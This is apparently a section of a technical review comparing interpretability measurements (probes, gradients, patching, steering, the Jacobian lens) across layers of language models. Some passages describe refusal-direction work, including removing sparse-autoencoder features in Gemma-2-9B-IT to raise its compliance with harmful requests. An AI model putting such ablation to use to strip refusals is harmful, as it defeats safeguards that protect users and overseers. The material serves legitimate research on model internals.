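Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% of the range of true effects for a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. In GPT-2, the gradient estimate of one attention head's effect was 4.4 times too small, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th.

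The errors came mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network. The curvature of the full network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a researcher can't tell whether a component's estimate is reliable by examining that component alone.

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term, which needs one more backward pass. This reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations and cut the number-comparison error in Gemma-2-2B to 0.6%. In the remaining case, on Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the path into five steps reduced it to 18%. On factual recall, errors of 36–66% remained after the single-step correction. For Pythia-410M, even averaging gradients from ten points along the path left an error of 64%, although this method converges on the exact effect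 as the number of points grows. This may be because most of the change happens within a short stretch of the path, as it does for b.

The output measure may explain some of these errors. Heimersheim and Nanda note that most patching effects are roughly linear in logits, while log-probabilities can saturate. Zhang and Wang used the log-probability of the correct token, so using the difference between two logits might have given smaller errors.

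Gradients can also overstate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted gradient-based estimates of effects against the exact effects for the connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the connection with the highest estimate, the output changed quickly at the start of the path and then levelled off, the reverse of what happens with b.

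These errors follow patterns, so the estimates for some components can stay wrong no matter how many prompts they are averaged over. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. On a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign, and a component with a large error on one prompt tended to have a similar error on others.

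The regularity also makes the errors easier to correct. Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17–26% less error than spending the same time checking the largest estimates. For average effects on factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error. Most of these experiments patched individual heads or neurons. Replacing a layer's whole activation is usually a bigger change, so there is no reason to expect the gradient to do better there.

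### What the averaged Jacobian captures

The J-lens depends on both of these links, since it averages gradients over prompts and then uses the result to read whole activations. For any distribution, the average effect of a small step u is the average of g · u, which equals the average gradient times u. A token's J-lens vector is therefore exactly the direction in which one small step, identical in every context, raises that token's score fastest on average, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out. This makes the vector a principled choice for steering, but it doesn't explain why the lens should also work as a readout.

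Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation based on Stein's identity. They consider the function that maps an activation to the average of the final-layer activations at the same and later tokens. If the activations are Gaussian, the average Jacobian is the best linear map for predicting that average in the least-squares sense. For other distributions, they derive the exact gap between the two:

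least-squares map − average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), r(h))

Here f(h) is the quantity to predict, and r(h) measures how far the slope of the log-density at h departs from that of a normal distribution. If f is linear, the gap is zero whatever the distribution, so the average Jacobian can differ from the best linear map only when the activations are non-Gaussian and the network is nonlinear. The best linear map also has its own error when f is nonlinear, because it can't fit a curve exactly.

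In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the last layer. They suggest that this explains why the J-lens gives poor readings in early layers. The pattern is also compatible with Anthropic's suggestion that early layers may not yet contain concepts the model can put into words. Yan and colleagues' formula for the combined error adds the map's squared error to the prediction's squared error without weighting the map's error by how much the activations vary in each direction. The formula is therefore correct only for uncorrelated activations with equal variance in every direction.

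Yan and colleagues next examined which token pairs contribute most to the average and found that a small share accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs linked a token to itself or a close neighbour. Others involved tokens that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the score for finding hidden concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5.

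The gain suggests that weak pairs add noise to the lens, but it did not appear on multi-step questions, where the score fell from 16.6 to 16.4. The gain also doesn't test the argument from Stein's identity. The researchers describe the work as still in progress.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish the size of the resulting error, which also depends on how nonlinear the later layers are. Anthropic's comparison of lenses gives indirect evidence that the difference matters, because the tuned lens, a fitted linear predictor, showed the final answer earlier than the J-lens did. The tuned lens minimises a different error and predicts only the next token, so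 this isn't a direct test of the identity.

Ostrow and colleagues also object that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from 96 texts that included news, poems, recipes and computer code. Each Jacobian related the middle layer to the last layer one token later. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. In all four models, the average Jacobian's singular values had a visibly different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians. A researcher therefore can't use the average to infer how sensitive the model is on a particular prompt.

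Their own account splits the strength of a direction v in the average Jacobian J into three factors:

|Jv| = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the response to a small step along v. Lag coherence is the share of the response that remains after averaging over later tokens, and context coherence is the share that remains after averaging over prompts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. The equation is true by definition for any network, because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator of another. It helps separate the reasons a direction may be weak in the lens. In the toy model, coordinate d has a magnitude of 2 but a context coherence of 0, so its averaged response is 0. Coordinate c has a magnitude of 5 and a context coherence of 1, so it ranks first.

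Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the average Jacobian may account for almost none of the variation in the activations, or for almost all of it. The example of c also illustrates this result, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that J-lens directions explain only a small part of that variation. A probe can only use coordinates that vary, so a J-lens and a probe may well select different directions in the same layer.

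Ostrow and colleagues tested whether the factors predict what the lens selects by training two-layer transformers on artificial sequences governed by three hidden variables. They set the variables to differ in one factor at a time, and the strongest directions in the average Jacobian generally matched the variables in the predicted order. The measured context coherence was less accurate, with a much higher value for one variable that should have had a value of 0. The researchers haven't measured the three factors for concepts in a full-sized language model, so it is still unknown which factor determines what the J-lens shows in a model like Claude.

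## Studies that compare the measurements in the same model

Layer profiles can disagree because the methods estimate different quantities, or simply because the experimental setups differ. A researcher may read one token and change another, train the probe on one label and score the intervention on a different one, or make a much bigger change at one layer than at the next. *Refit the Probe* warns that even two profiles of the same kind aren't comparable if they have different targets. Six recent studies compare at least two measurements within one model. In each, some or all of the disagreement might disappear if the tokens, labels, directions and sizes of the changes matched.

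### Matching brackets and counting objects

Artificial tasks are a good starting point because the researcher knows what a correct solution must track. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained to continue strings of nested brackets such as "([]{})". Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. After "([", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "]".

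The identity of the top bracket, the nesting depth and a measure of distance were all readable from early in training. Blocking attention to the top of the stack sharply reduced accuracy on brackets that were far apart, while removing a low-dimensional part of the residual stream had comparatively little effect. The same contrast appeared in sentences built from templates.

This is good evidence that the models didn't depend on the particular directions the researchers removed. It is weaker evidence that attention matters more than the residual stream, because blocking attention is the more severe intervention. It cuts off everything a closing bracket could learn directly from its partner, while removing a few dimensions may leave other copies of the same information. When *Refit the Probe* removed 32 directions from a transformer trained on a bracket task, the model lost most of its performance.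 A model also has to find the top of the stack before it can attend to it, and it computes its attention from the residual stream, so the residual stream must hold something the task needs, perhaps in other dimensions.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with patching in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into tiles and treats each tile as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the tiles, and the model uses this token to make its prediction. The model had 12 layers and counted the black shapes in each test image, from one to ten, with 100% accuracy.

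The researchers gave the model an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy with the rectangle deleted. The model answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. In the middle layers, copying the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square's token therefore already carried some information about the rest of the image, since copying an activation that described only the square would not have changed the answer. In the final layers, patching the token had no effect.

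The probes gave the opposite pattern. They recovered the total from one object's token poorly in the middle layers, but with more than 90% accuracy in the final layers. Their accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found these patterns across 20 pairs of images.

Part of the mismatch follows from the architecture, because patching a tile after the last attention step cannot affect CLS, however much information the tile contains. The middle-layer result for object tokens arises partly because the probe had to identify the exact total out of ten, while the patch only had to move the model from 1 to 2. Patching was also imprecise with more objects. In patches from a four-object image into a one-object image, the rectangle's token raised the answer only to 2, and also patching the tokens of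 any two squares never raised it to 4. The probes may also have underestimated what the middle layers contain, because they were trained on only 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers.

The probe and the patch show their clearest real disagreement at the CLS token in the middle layers, since both used the same token and the count was easy to decode. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into CLS at this stage. If so, later layers would replace the patched count with the recipient image's own.

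### Reading and steering an emotion

Wang and colleagues compared probing with steering in three pretrained models that accept text, audio and images, using five emotions and 375 samples. At each layer, they trained a probe on the activations from audio or images and tested whether it could identify the emotion in text. They then steered each model by adding an emotion's direction at one layer at a time, with the added vector's length set to 12% of the activation's length at that layer. A separate classifier estimated how strongly the model's replies to neutral prompts expressed the emotion.

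| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Correlation of the two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count the profiles as different if their peaks were at least five layers apart or if their correlation was below 0.30. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was 0.30 or higher, so layers that are better for reading also tend to be somewhat better for steering.

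The layer where a probe is most accurate means little if its accuracy is nearly the same at other layers. In the Qwen model, the probe peaked at layer 27 but had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for steering. Its accuracy on text was around 0.56, so the gap between the two layers was at most about 0.03, or four of the 125 text samples, which could easily be chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. After training, its probes classified nearly all of 164 concepts with at least 99% accuracy, so their scores could not be used to rank the layers.

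The more reliable finding is that layer 27 works well for reading but poorly for steering. Adding the joy direction there raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Layer 27 is the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from 0), so the added direction can affect the reply only through the unembedding. A direction that captures the mood of a text needn't be similar to the unembedding vectors of the words that express that mood.

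Wang and colleagues exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of layer when they put it at about 26-fold. They compare steering at four layers together (an increase of 0.55) with steering at layer 27 alone. Steering at layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, and its confidence interval just included zero. Any ratio to the layer 27 effect is also unstable, because that effect is small and uncertain. In the full sweep, which used more samples, steering at layer 18 raised joy by 0.19, while steering at the best layers for anger and sadness raised those emotions by only 0.08 and 0.04.

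To explain the pattern, the researchers propose that steering needs both readable information and enough later layers to act on it:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, L_max is the last layer, θ is the minimum accuracy, and τ is the minimum number of remaining layers. The researchers fitted θ and τ to each model separately. The formula then correctly predicted layer 20 for Qwen, but its prediction of layer 16 for Phi-4 was one layer too late. This is weak support for the formula, because it has two adjustable numbers to match one peak in each model.

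The formula predicted that steering in MiniCPM would peak at layer 10, but it peaked at layer 19. No choice of θ and τ could have fixed this, because the formula can never place the steering peak after the reading peak. Past the reading peak, the probe's accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can grow. Wang and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM has a third requirement, such as a minimum depth for steering to work.

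Alternatively, the peak at layer 19 may not be meaningful. When the researchers steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together, the effect was only 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since one of the three models hardly responded to steering, there is also less support for their conclusion that the best steering layer falls between 48% and 74% of the depth in every model.

The probe and the intervention differed in other ways. The probe used an average over all the input tokens, whereas steering changed the activations while the model generated its reply. The steering direction came from the difference between emotional and neutral samples, not from the probe. A better-matched experiment might find a smaller gap, though probably not at the last layer.

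### Diagnoses in medical notes

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, studied 11 Qwen and Gemma models using hospital discharge summaries, sorted by main diagnosis into 17 disease chapters such as circulatory and respiratory disease. To identify the chapters from the models' activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes an activation with a few features from a large learned dictionary. The best single feature separated a chapter's summaries from the rest about equally well at every depth they could examine, with a peak AUROC of 0.70–0.92 depending on the model.

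The effect of steering varied much more across layers than readability did. The researchers asked each model to identify the chapter by letter, added the chapter's direction at the last token, and measured the change in the correct letter's probability. In Qwen3-8B-Base, this probability varied by 0.283 across injection strengths at some layers, but by only 0.022 at later layers where the chapters were just as readable.

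Part of this 13-fold difference may come from the size of the intervention. The researchers tried the same absolute strengths at every layer, while the activations' projection onto the chapter directions grew 130-fold from the first layer to the last. An injection that overwhelms an early activation may therefore barely change a late one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues later steered longer answers, they scaled the injection to the model's activations.

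The best combination of layer and strength raised the correct letter's probability by 0.069, from a baseline of 0.376. Most of the 0.283 swing was therefore probably a fall in the probability under negative or excessive injections, rather than an improvement. Random directions of the same strength account for some of the improvement, but about 0.044 appears to be specific to the right chapter, which supports the claim that the direction can influence the model's answer.

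The distance between the best layers for reading and steering is less clear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues state that these layers differ in all five Qwen models, but layer 23 is both the listed reading peak and the best steering layer in Qwen3-8B-Base. Readability is so similar across layers that the exact peak matters little. The best steering layers were in the second half of the Qwen models, but between layers 2 and 11 in the Gemma models, where the steering effects were at most 0.019.

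As in the emotion study, the readout and injection positions didn't match. The researchers read an average over the whole note but injected at the last token. Several answer options also paired a disease category with the wrong codes from ICD-9, the coding system the researchers used. For example, one paired circulatory disease with 460–519, the codes for respiratory disease. A model that relied on the codes would have chosen a different letter from one that relied on the names.

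*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) controlled the size of the intervention directly. It moved activations from failing runs part of the way towards the clean ones, and in each of 72 cases the step had the same length at all six layers tested. The output margin improved by 0.02 at layer 40, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. Step length therefore can't explain why the intervention at layer 54 improved the margin most, although the steps may still have differed in size relative to the activations at each layer.

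### Which country did the question mention?

The token and the direction did match in an experiment by Wei, Fang and colleagues (*From Parameters to Answers*, 2026). They asked Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" For a pair of countries on different continents, such as Kenya and China, they subtracted one question's last-token activation from the other's. They then removed the parts of this difference that encoded the continent or a general choice between two items. The remaining direction distinguished a question about Kenya from one about China.

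The researchers built this direction from one wording of the question and tested it on two others, using 24 new pairs of countries. Readouts along it were correct for the country in all 96 test questions at all 36 layers. The researchers then deleted the difference between the two countries along this direction by moving the activation to the midpoint, and measured how much the margin between the right continent and the other one fell. They counted the fall as an effect only if it exceeded the largest average fall from eight random changes of the same length. It did so only at layers 28–36, with a peak at layer 32.

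This is the most convincing disagreement of the six, because the readout and the intervention used the same direction at the same token. But the readout only had to show which of two known countries the question mentioned, so even a tiny consistent trace was enough. In the first 12 layers, the part that the researchers deleted was only about 0.9% as long as the whole activation. It reached 5% at layer 27 and 10% at layer 28, where deletion first had a clear effect.

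The random changes were equally small at each layer, so they controlled for general damage but not for this growth. Later layers might not respond to the direction until layer 28, or they might respond to it all along but receive too little of it before then to have much effect. The gradient would help to distinguish these two explanations because it gives the effect per unit of change. A third explanation is redundancy. Early in the network, the country's name is still available at its own token, so later layers can retrieve it again after a deletion at the last token. Cheng and Zhang's failure to transfer a task by patching one position may have had a similar cause.

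Even at layer 32, the model still preferred the right continent for all 96 questions after the direction was deleted, though by a smaller margin. Reversing the direction changed its preference in 15 questions, while replacing the entire activation with the other country's changed it in all 96. Much of what determines the answer at that layer therefore lies outside the direction.

The choice of direction can also change the profile. In a different task, a question named two countries and asked about the first or the second. A single direction for "first" versus "second", fitted across all pairs, had less effect in later layers than in earlier ones, but in Qwen, directions fitted to each pair still had an effect in later layers. The Llama and Gemma models tested didn't share a common pattern either, and Llama showed no sustained range of layers where changing the request mattered. The range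 28–36 was therefore found for one kind of direction in one Qwen model.

### Typos, divergence and repair

Labiosa and colleagues compared three profiles across the layers of five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models school-level maths problems containing typos, misplaced spaces, homophones and similar errors. By "sensitivity" they mean the divergence described earlier, which is how far the activations move when the input changes, and they measured causality by patching. They also trained small repairs at different depths to see where these helped.

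In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, divergence was largest in the early layers and had fallen by 21–60% by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth. The growth was stronger in larger Qwen models. Divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times as large as in the shallowest third in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 4.1 times as large in a 14-billion-parameter model. Two models were also tested on other benchmarks, and in each model divergence changed with depth in nearly the same way on all three benchmarks.

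Divergence is therefore a fairly stable property of a model but a poor predictor of how many correct answers the model loses. On three new kinds of typo, the final-layer divergence in Llama-3 was more than four times that in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, and Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

For the patching profile, the researchers used problems that a model solved on clean text but failed on corrupted text. They restored the clean activations at one layer and counted how many answers became correct. As a control, they restored all layers at once, which should correct nearly all the answers. They trusted a model's patching results only if this control corrected at least 80% of the answers.

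| Model | Answers rescued by restoring every layer | Correlation of divergence and patching across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 65% at most | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

In the two models that passed, patching worked best where divergence was low. Labiosa and colleagues argue that two noisy measurements of the same thing would correlate positively, not strongly negatively. This is a fair argument that divergence and patching measure different things, but it doesn't show that gradient sensitivity would also disagree with patching, because divergence doesn't involve the output.

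The correlations are also much less certain than their p-values imply. The researchers report p < 0.001 for both models, but they estimate that each profile contains only three to five independent data points, because neighbouring layers have similar values. Five independent points have 120 possible orderings, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance with a probability of 2/120, or about 0.017.

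The negative correlation in Llama-3 may be largely an artifact of the patching method. The model writes a long solution, and each new token attends to the prompt at every layer. If the patch covers the whole prompt, as seems likely, restoring layer 2 gives the new tokens clean prompt activations from that layer up, while restoring layer 30 leaves the activations in all lower layers corrupted. Patching would then become less effective with depth, regardless of where the damage occurs. Because divergence in Llama-3 rises with depth, this effect alone would almost guarantee a negative correlation between the two profiles.

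This doesn't explain the result for Phi-3.5, where divergence is largest in the early layers and patching works best at layers 1–8. That pattern suggests a positive correlation, which is hard to reconcile with the reported −0.88.

Divergence can still help predict which answers fail. In Phi-3.5, it hardly distinguished failed answers from correct ones in layers 0–14, and distinguished them best in layers 28–32. This is compatible with the patching result, because damage that begins early may become easy to detect only later. Someone building a monitor would then use the late layers, even though restoring the early layers rescues more answers.

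To test whether a repair should go in those early layers, Labiosa and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, in one group of layers at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Worst group of layers | Deepest group | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 (layers 27–31) | −8.6 |
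| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 (layers 24–27) | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 (layers 27–31) | −9.9 |

The adapters were mostly harmful, and the deepest ones did the least harm. The researchers suggest that an adapter in an early layer disturbs every later layer, even on clean text. The total disturbance they measured was largest for the earliest adapters, which is partly unavoidable because these have more later layers to disturb.

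They also conclude that the layers identified by patching are the worst places for a repair, but the data don't support so strong a claim. Adapters in layers 0–4, where patching worked well in both Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, lowered scores by only 1.4 and 2.5 points. In Phi-3.5, the worst group of layers for an adapter is just past the best layers for patching. In Llama-3, a repeat experiment found an even worse group, layers 10–14, which is also past the best layers for patching. The results support the weaker conclusion that successful patching at a layer doesn't make it a good place for an adapter.

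An earlier version of the experiment led to the opposite recommendation. It cut off the models' solutions after 100 tokens and counted unfinished ones as empty, which favoured any change that made solutions shorter. With a longer limit, an apparent gain of 7.3 points in the middle layers of Phi-3.5 became a loss of 3.5 points.

Research on editing facts had already found a similar gap. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, reported that causal tracing doesn't reveal which layer is best to edit. This qualified the more encouraging result in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Hase's paper as a precedent for their own finding, but Hase's paper compares two interventions and doesn't concern readability. Causal tracing restores an activation for one prompt. An edit changes the weights, so it has to produce a new answer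 across many prompts without changing other facts. There is no strong reason to expect both to work best at the same layer.

Labiosa and colleagues used a gradient measure that differs from gradient sensitivity as defined here. For each layer, they calculated how strongly the model's prediction error on clean problems responded to small changes in some of that layer's attention weights. In the first three models, this measure and another based on the structure of the weights were correlated with how well adapters worked, although the correlations for Phi-3.5 had the opposite signs to those for the other two. They then used the measures to predict the best layers in two new models. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose layers 8–11, where adapters worked worst. In Gemma, adapters made almost no difference at any depth. These results show that the measures can't be used to choose where to put an adapter,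 but they provide little evidence about how the output responds to changes in an activation.

### The missing three-way comparison

None of the six studies compares the Jacobian of the output with respect to an activation against both a readout and an intervention. The J-lens experiments come close, but they used the Jacobian as a readout and a source of directions, not as a measure of how sensitive the output is to activations at each layer. Zhang and Wang compared gradients with exact patches but did not use a probe.

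A matched comparison would need little beyond an ordinary patching experiment. With 200 pairs of prompts like the lock and melon questions, a researcher could train a probe at each layer on the last-token activations from half the pairs and test it on the rest. For each test pair, the researcher would take the difference between the two activations along the probe's direction, multiply it by the gradient to predict the effect on the refusal margin, and then make the same change to measure the effect. All three profiles would then use the same token, direction and set of prompts, and the gradient prediction and the intervention would also use the same size of change. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the pairs would show how uncertain the location of each peak is.

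In the table, layer numbers follow each study's own numbering.

| Study | Measures compared | Peak layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* | Probes; blocking attention; removing parts of the residual stream | Compares attention with the residual stream, not layer peaks | The interventions differ greatly in severity |
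| Huang and Chang (vision model) | Probes; patching | Object tokens: reading best in final layers, patching effective in early and middle ones. CLS: readable from middle layers, patching effective in final ones | The probe identifies an exact count, while a patch only has to shift it |
| Wang and colleagues | Probes; steering | Reading 27, 25 and 10; steering 20, 15 and 19 (Qwen, Phi-4, MiniCPM) | Flat reading profile in Qwen; little response to steering in MiniCPM |
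| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder features; steering | Reading nearly flat; steering best at layer 23 in Qwen3-8B-Base | Same absolute strength at every layer; different tokens for reading and steering |
| Wei and colleagues | Position along a direction; deleting or reversing that part | Reading perfect at all 36 layers; deletion effective at 28–36, best at 32 | The deleted part is about ten times larger, relative to the activation, at layer 28 than in the early layers |
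| Labiosa and colleagues | Divergence; patching; adapters; weight gradients | Phi-3.5: divergence early, patching 1–8, adapters 27–31. Llama-3: divergence late, patching 1, adapters 27–31 | Three to five independent data points per profile; no gradient with respect to activations |

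## Testing whether a layer's signal is specific to its target

A layer can score highly on any of the three measurements for reasons that have little to do with the target. A patch at layer 24 that greatly lowers the refusal margin may have disrupted the whole computation, in which case it would have changed the answer to a geography question just as much. A probe at the same layer may identify harmful prompts almost perfectly, but if most of the harmful prompts in the dataset are commands and most of the harmless ones are questions, it may only have learned to tell commands from questions.

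Specificity is how far a signal or effect exceeds what matched controls give. Each measurement needs its own controls:

| Measurement | Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The same kind of probe, trained on random labels | The probe can fit any labels |
| Probe | Classes with matching topics, wording and length | The label travels with something else |
| Gradient | Gradients of unrelated margins | Every output is sensitive to this layer |
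| Patch | A random change of equal size | Any disturbance has this effect |
| Patch | An activation from the wrong source prompt | Any ordinary activation has this effect |
| Patch | The effect on an off-target outcome | The patch changes everything |

### Random labels and matched data for probes

A perfect fit means little when a probe has far more weights than training examples. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted linear classifiers to only 10 prompts per category. Any labels would have given a perfect fit, so they used the classifiers only to suggest directions. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a regression to the activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The fit was perfect at every layer, so Cacioli could not use it to choose the best layer as planned.

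Held-out prompts solve part of this problem, since a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new prompts. A control task is a harder test, which assigns a random label to each word, so every prompt with "lock" might get a 1 and every prompt with "melon" a 0. Each word keeps its label in the test set, so a probe that recognises words can score well on new prompts too. If a probe scores 95% on harmfulness and 93% on the control task, it could have learned to classify harmfulness by memorising a label for each word.

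Random labels can't reveal that the real label is correlated with another property, because shuffling removes the labels' relationship to both properties. Testing for such a correlation requires matched data. Cacioli found that the distances between number activations follow ratios, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. But small numbers are much more common in text than large ones, so the pattern might have reflected frequency. Cacioli repeated the analysis on 26 nouns with matching frequencies. The distances between the nouns correlated with their meanings (0.41–0.66) but only weakly with frequency (0.04–0.17), so frequency alone probably doesn't explain the pattern for numbers.

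Matching two sets of prompts on one property can introduce a difference in another. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as a request for malware with a prompt about how security teams contain malware. This controlled for topic, but the harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary requests from safety benchmarks. The direction that separated the two groups had an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every language-model layer tested, and the researchers think the templates probably contributed to this high score. A probe for jailbreak success has a similar problem, since success may correlate with how harmful the request is.

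### Unrelated margins for gradients

The gradient for "Sorry" against "Sure" and the one for "Paris" against "Rome" come from the same Jacobian. If that matrix stretches most vectors strongly at some layer, both gradients will be long there, and a long refusal gradient is weak evidence of anything specific to refusal. A researcher can check this by computing gradients for perhaps 50 unrelated token pairs on the same prompt. The pairs should have unembedding differences about as long as the one between "Sorry" and "Sure", since a longer difference tends to give a longer gradient at every layer.

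Dividing the length of the refusal gradient by the average length of the control gradients also makes it easier to compare layers with different activation sizes, because activation size affects the refusal and control gradients equally.

The same control works for a single direction. If a small step along a harm probe's direction raises the refusal margin by 0.5 and typically changes unrelated margins by 0.4, the model is sensitive to that direction in general. If unrelated margins change by only 0.02, the sensitivity is much more specific to refusal.

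### Three controls for patching

A ceiling control checks that a patch can work at all. Specificity controls check whether a different patch would have worked just as well.

The simplest control is a random change of equal size. When the experimenter adds a direction to an activation, the random direction can have the same length. Matching the size is harder when the experimenter removes a direction, because an activation typically has only a small component along a random direction but may have a much larger one along a direction fitted to the data. Removing the random direction can therefore have almost no effect simply because it barely changes the activation. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter should move the activation the same distance in both cases.

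A wrong-source patch uses a real activation that lacks the property under study. To test whether the lock prompt's activation restores refusal in the melon run, the researcher would also patch in the activation from "How do I bake bread?" This controls for the disturbance from mixing two prompts. Random numbers may exaggerate that disturbance because they don't resemble a normal activation.

To test an off-target outcome, the researcher applies the same patch but measures a different behavior. For example, if the patch makes the model refuse, the researcher can check whether it also makes the model worse at arithmetic or changes how it answers a different kind of sensitive question.

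### Ratios and differences

In this invented example, a target patch copies an activation from a prompt that the model refuses, and a control patch copies one from an unrelated prompt. The numbers are changes in the refusal margin.

| Layer | Target patch | Control patch | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.2 |

Layer 24 has the largest target effect, but patching in an unrelated activation there has nearly as large an effect. The part that depends on the source being a refused prompt is only 0.10 at layer 24, compared with 0.50 at layer 12.

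The difference and the ratio agree in this example, but they can disagree when the control effect is close to zero. Suppose that at layer 3 the target patch moves the margin by 0.02 and the control patch moves it by 0.001. The ratio is 20, the highest of the three layers, although the target patch barely changes the margin. The ratio is also unstable, because if a few more prompts raised the control estimate to 0.004, it would fall to 5. The ratio is undefined if the control effect is exactly zero.

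The difference alone is also insufficient, because it doesn't show what fraction of the effect is specific to the target. Effects of 5.0 and 4.5 differ by 0.50, the same as at layer 12, but nine tenths of the larger effect is unspecific. Researchers should therefore report the ratio, the difference and both effects, with a confidence interval for the difference.

The number of random directions used as controls also matters. With ten controls, a direction no different from them would still have the largest effect one time in 11. Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate of each effect more precise but doesn't change this figure.

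### Leakage between two kinds of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova obtained results much like those in the invented example. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model with 42 layers, which refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" At three layers, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features most associated with harmful requests, and removed them. Another model then rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the increase in this rating, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers give them.

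| Layer | Harmful requests (target) | Questions about the model (off-target) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| 20 | 0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | 0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) | 0.80 | 17 |
| 31 | 0.75 (0.15 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.05 to 1.35) | 0.10 | 1.2 |

The target effect is almost the same at layers 20 and 31, so the off-target column is the only sign of a change between them. At layer 31, the removed features were mostly associated with refusal language, such as apologies and warnings, which both kinds of refusal could share. The ratio of 17 is a poor summary of layer 20 because the off-target effect there is indistinguishable from zero. The leakage is also uncertain, since each result comes from about 20 prompts and the two off-target intervals overlap.

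Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms. The leakage is at least as consistent with another possibility they considered, in which separate detectors feed one shared stage that produces refusals.

How large and specific an effect appears also depends on which outcome is measured. When the researchers removed the layer-20 features for questions about the model, a classifier that looks for refusal phrases found that refusals of those questions fell from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. But the compliance rating rose by only 0.20, with an interval that included zero, because the model had mostly switched from formal refusals to evasive answers.

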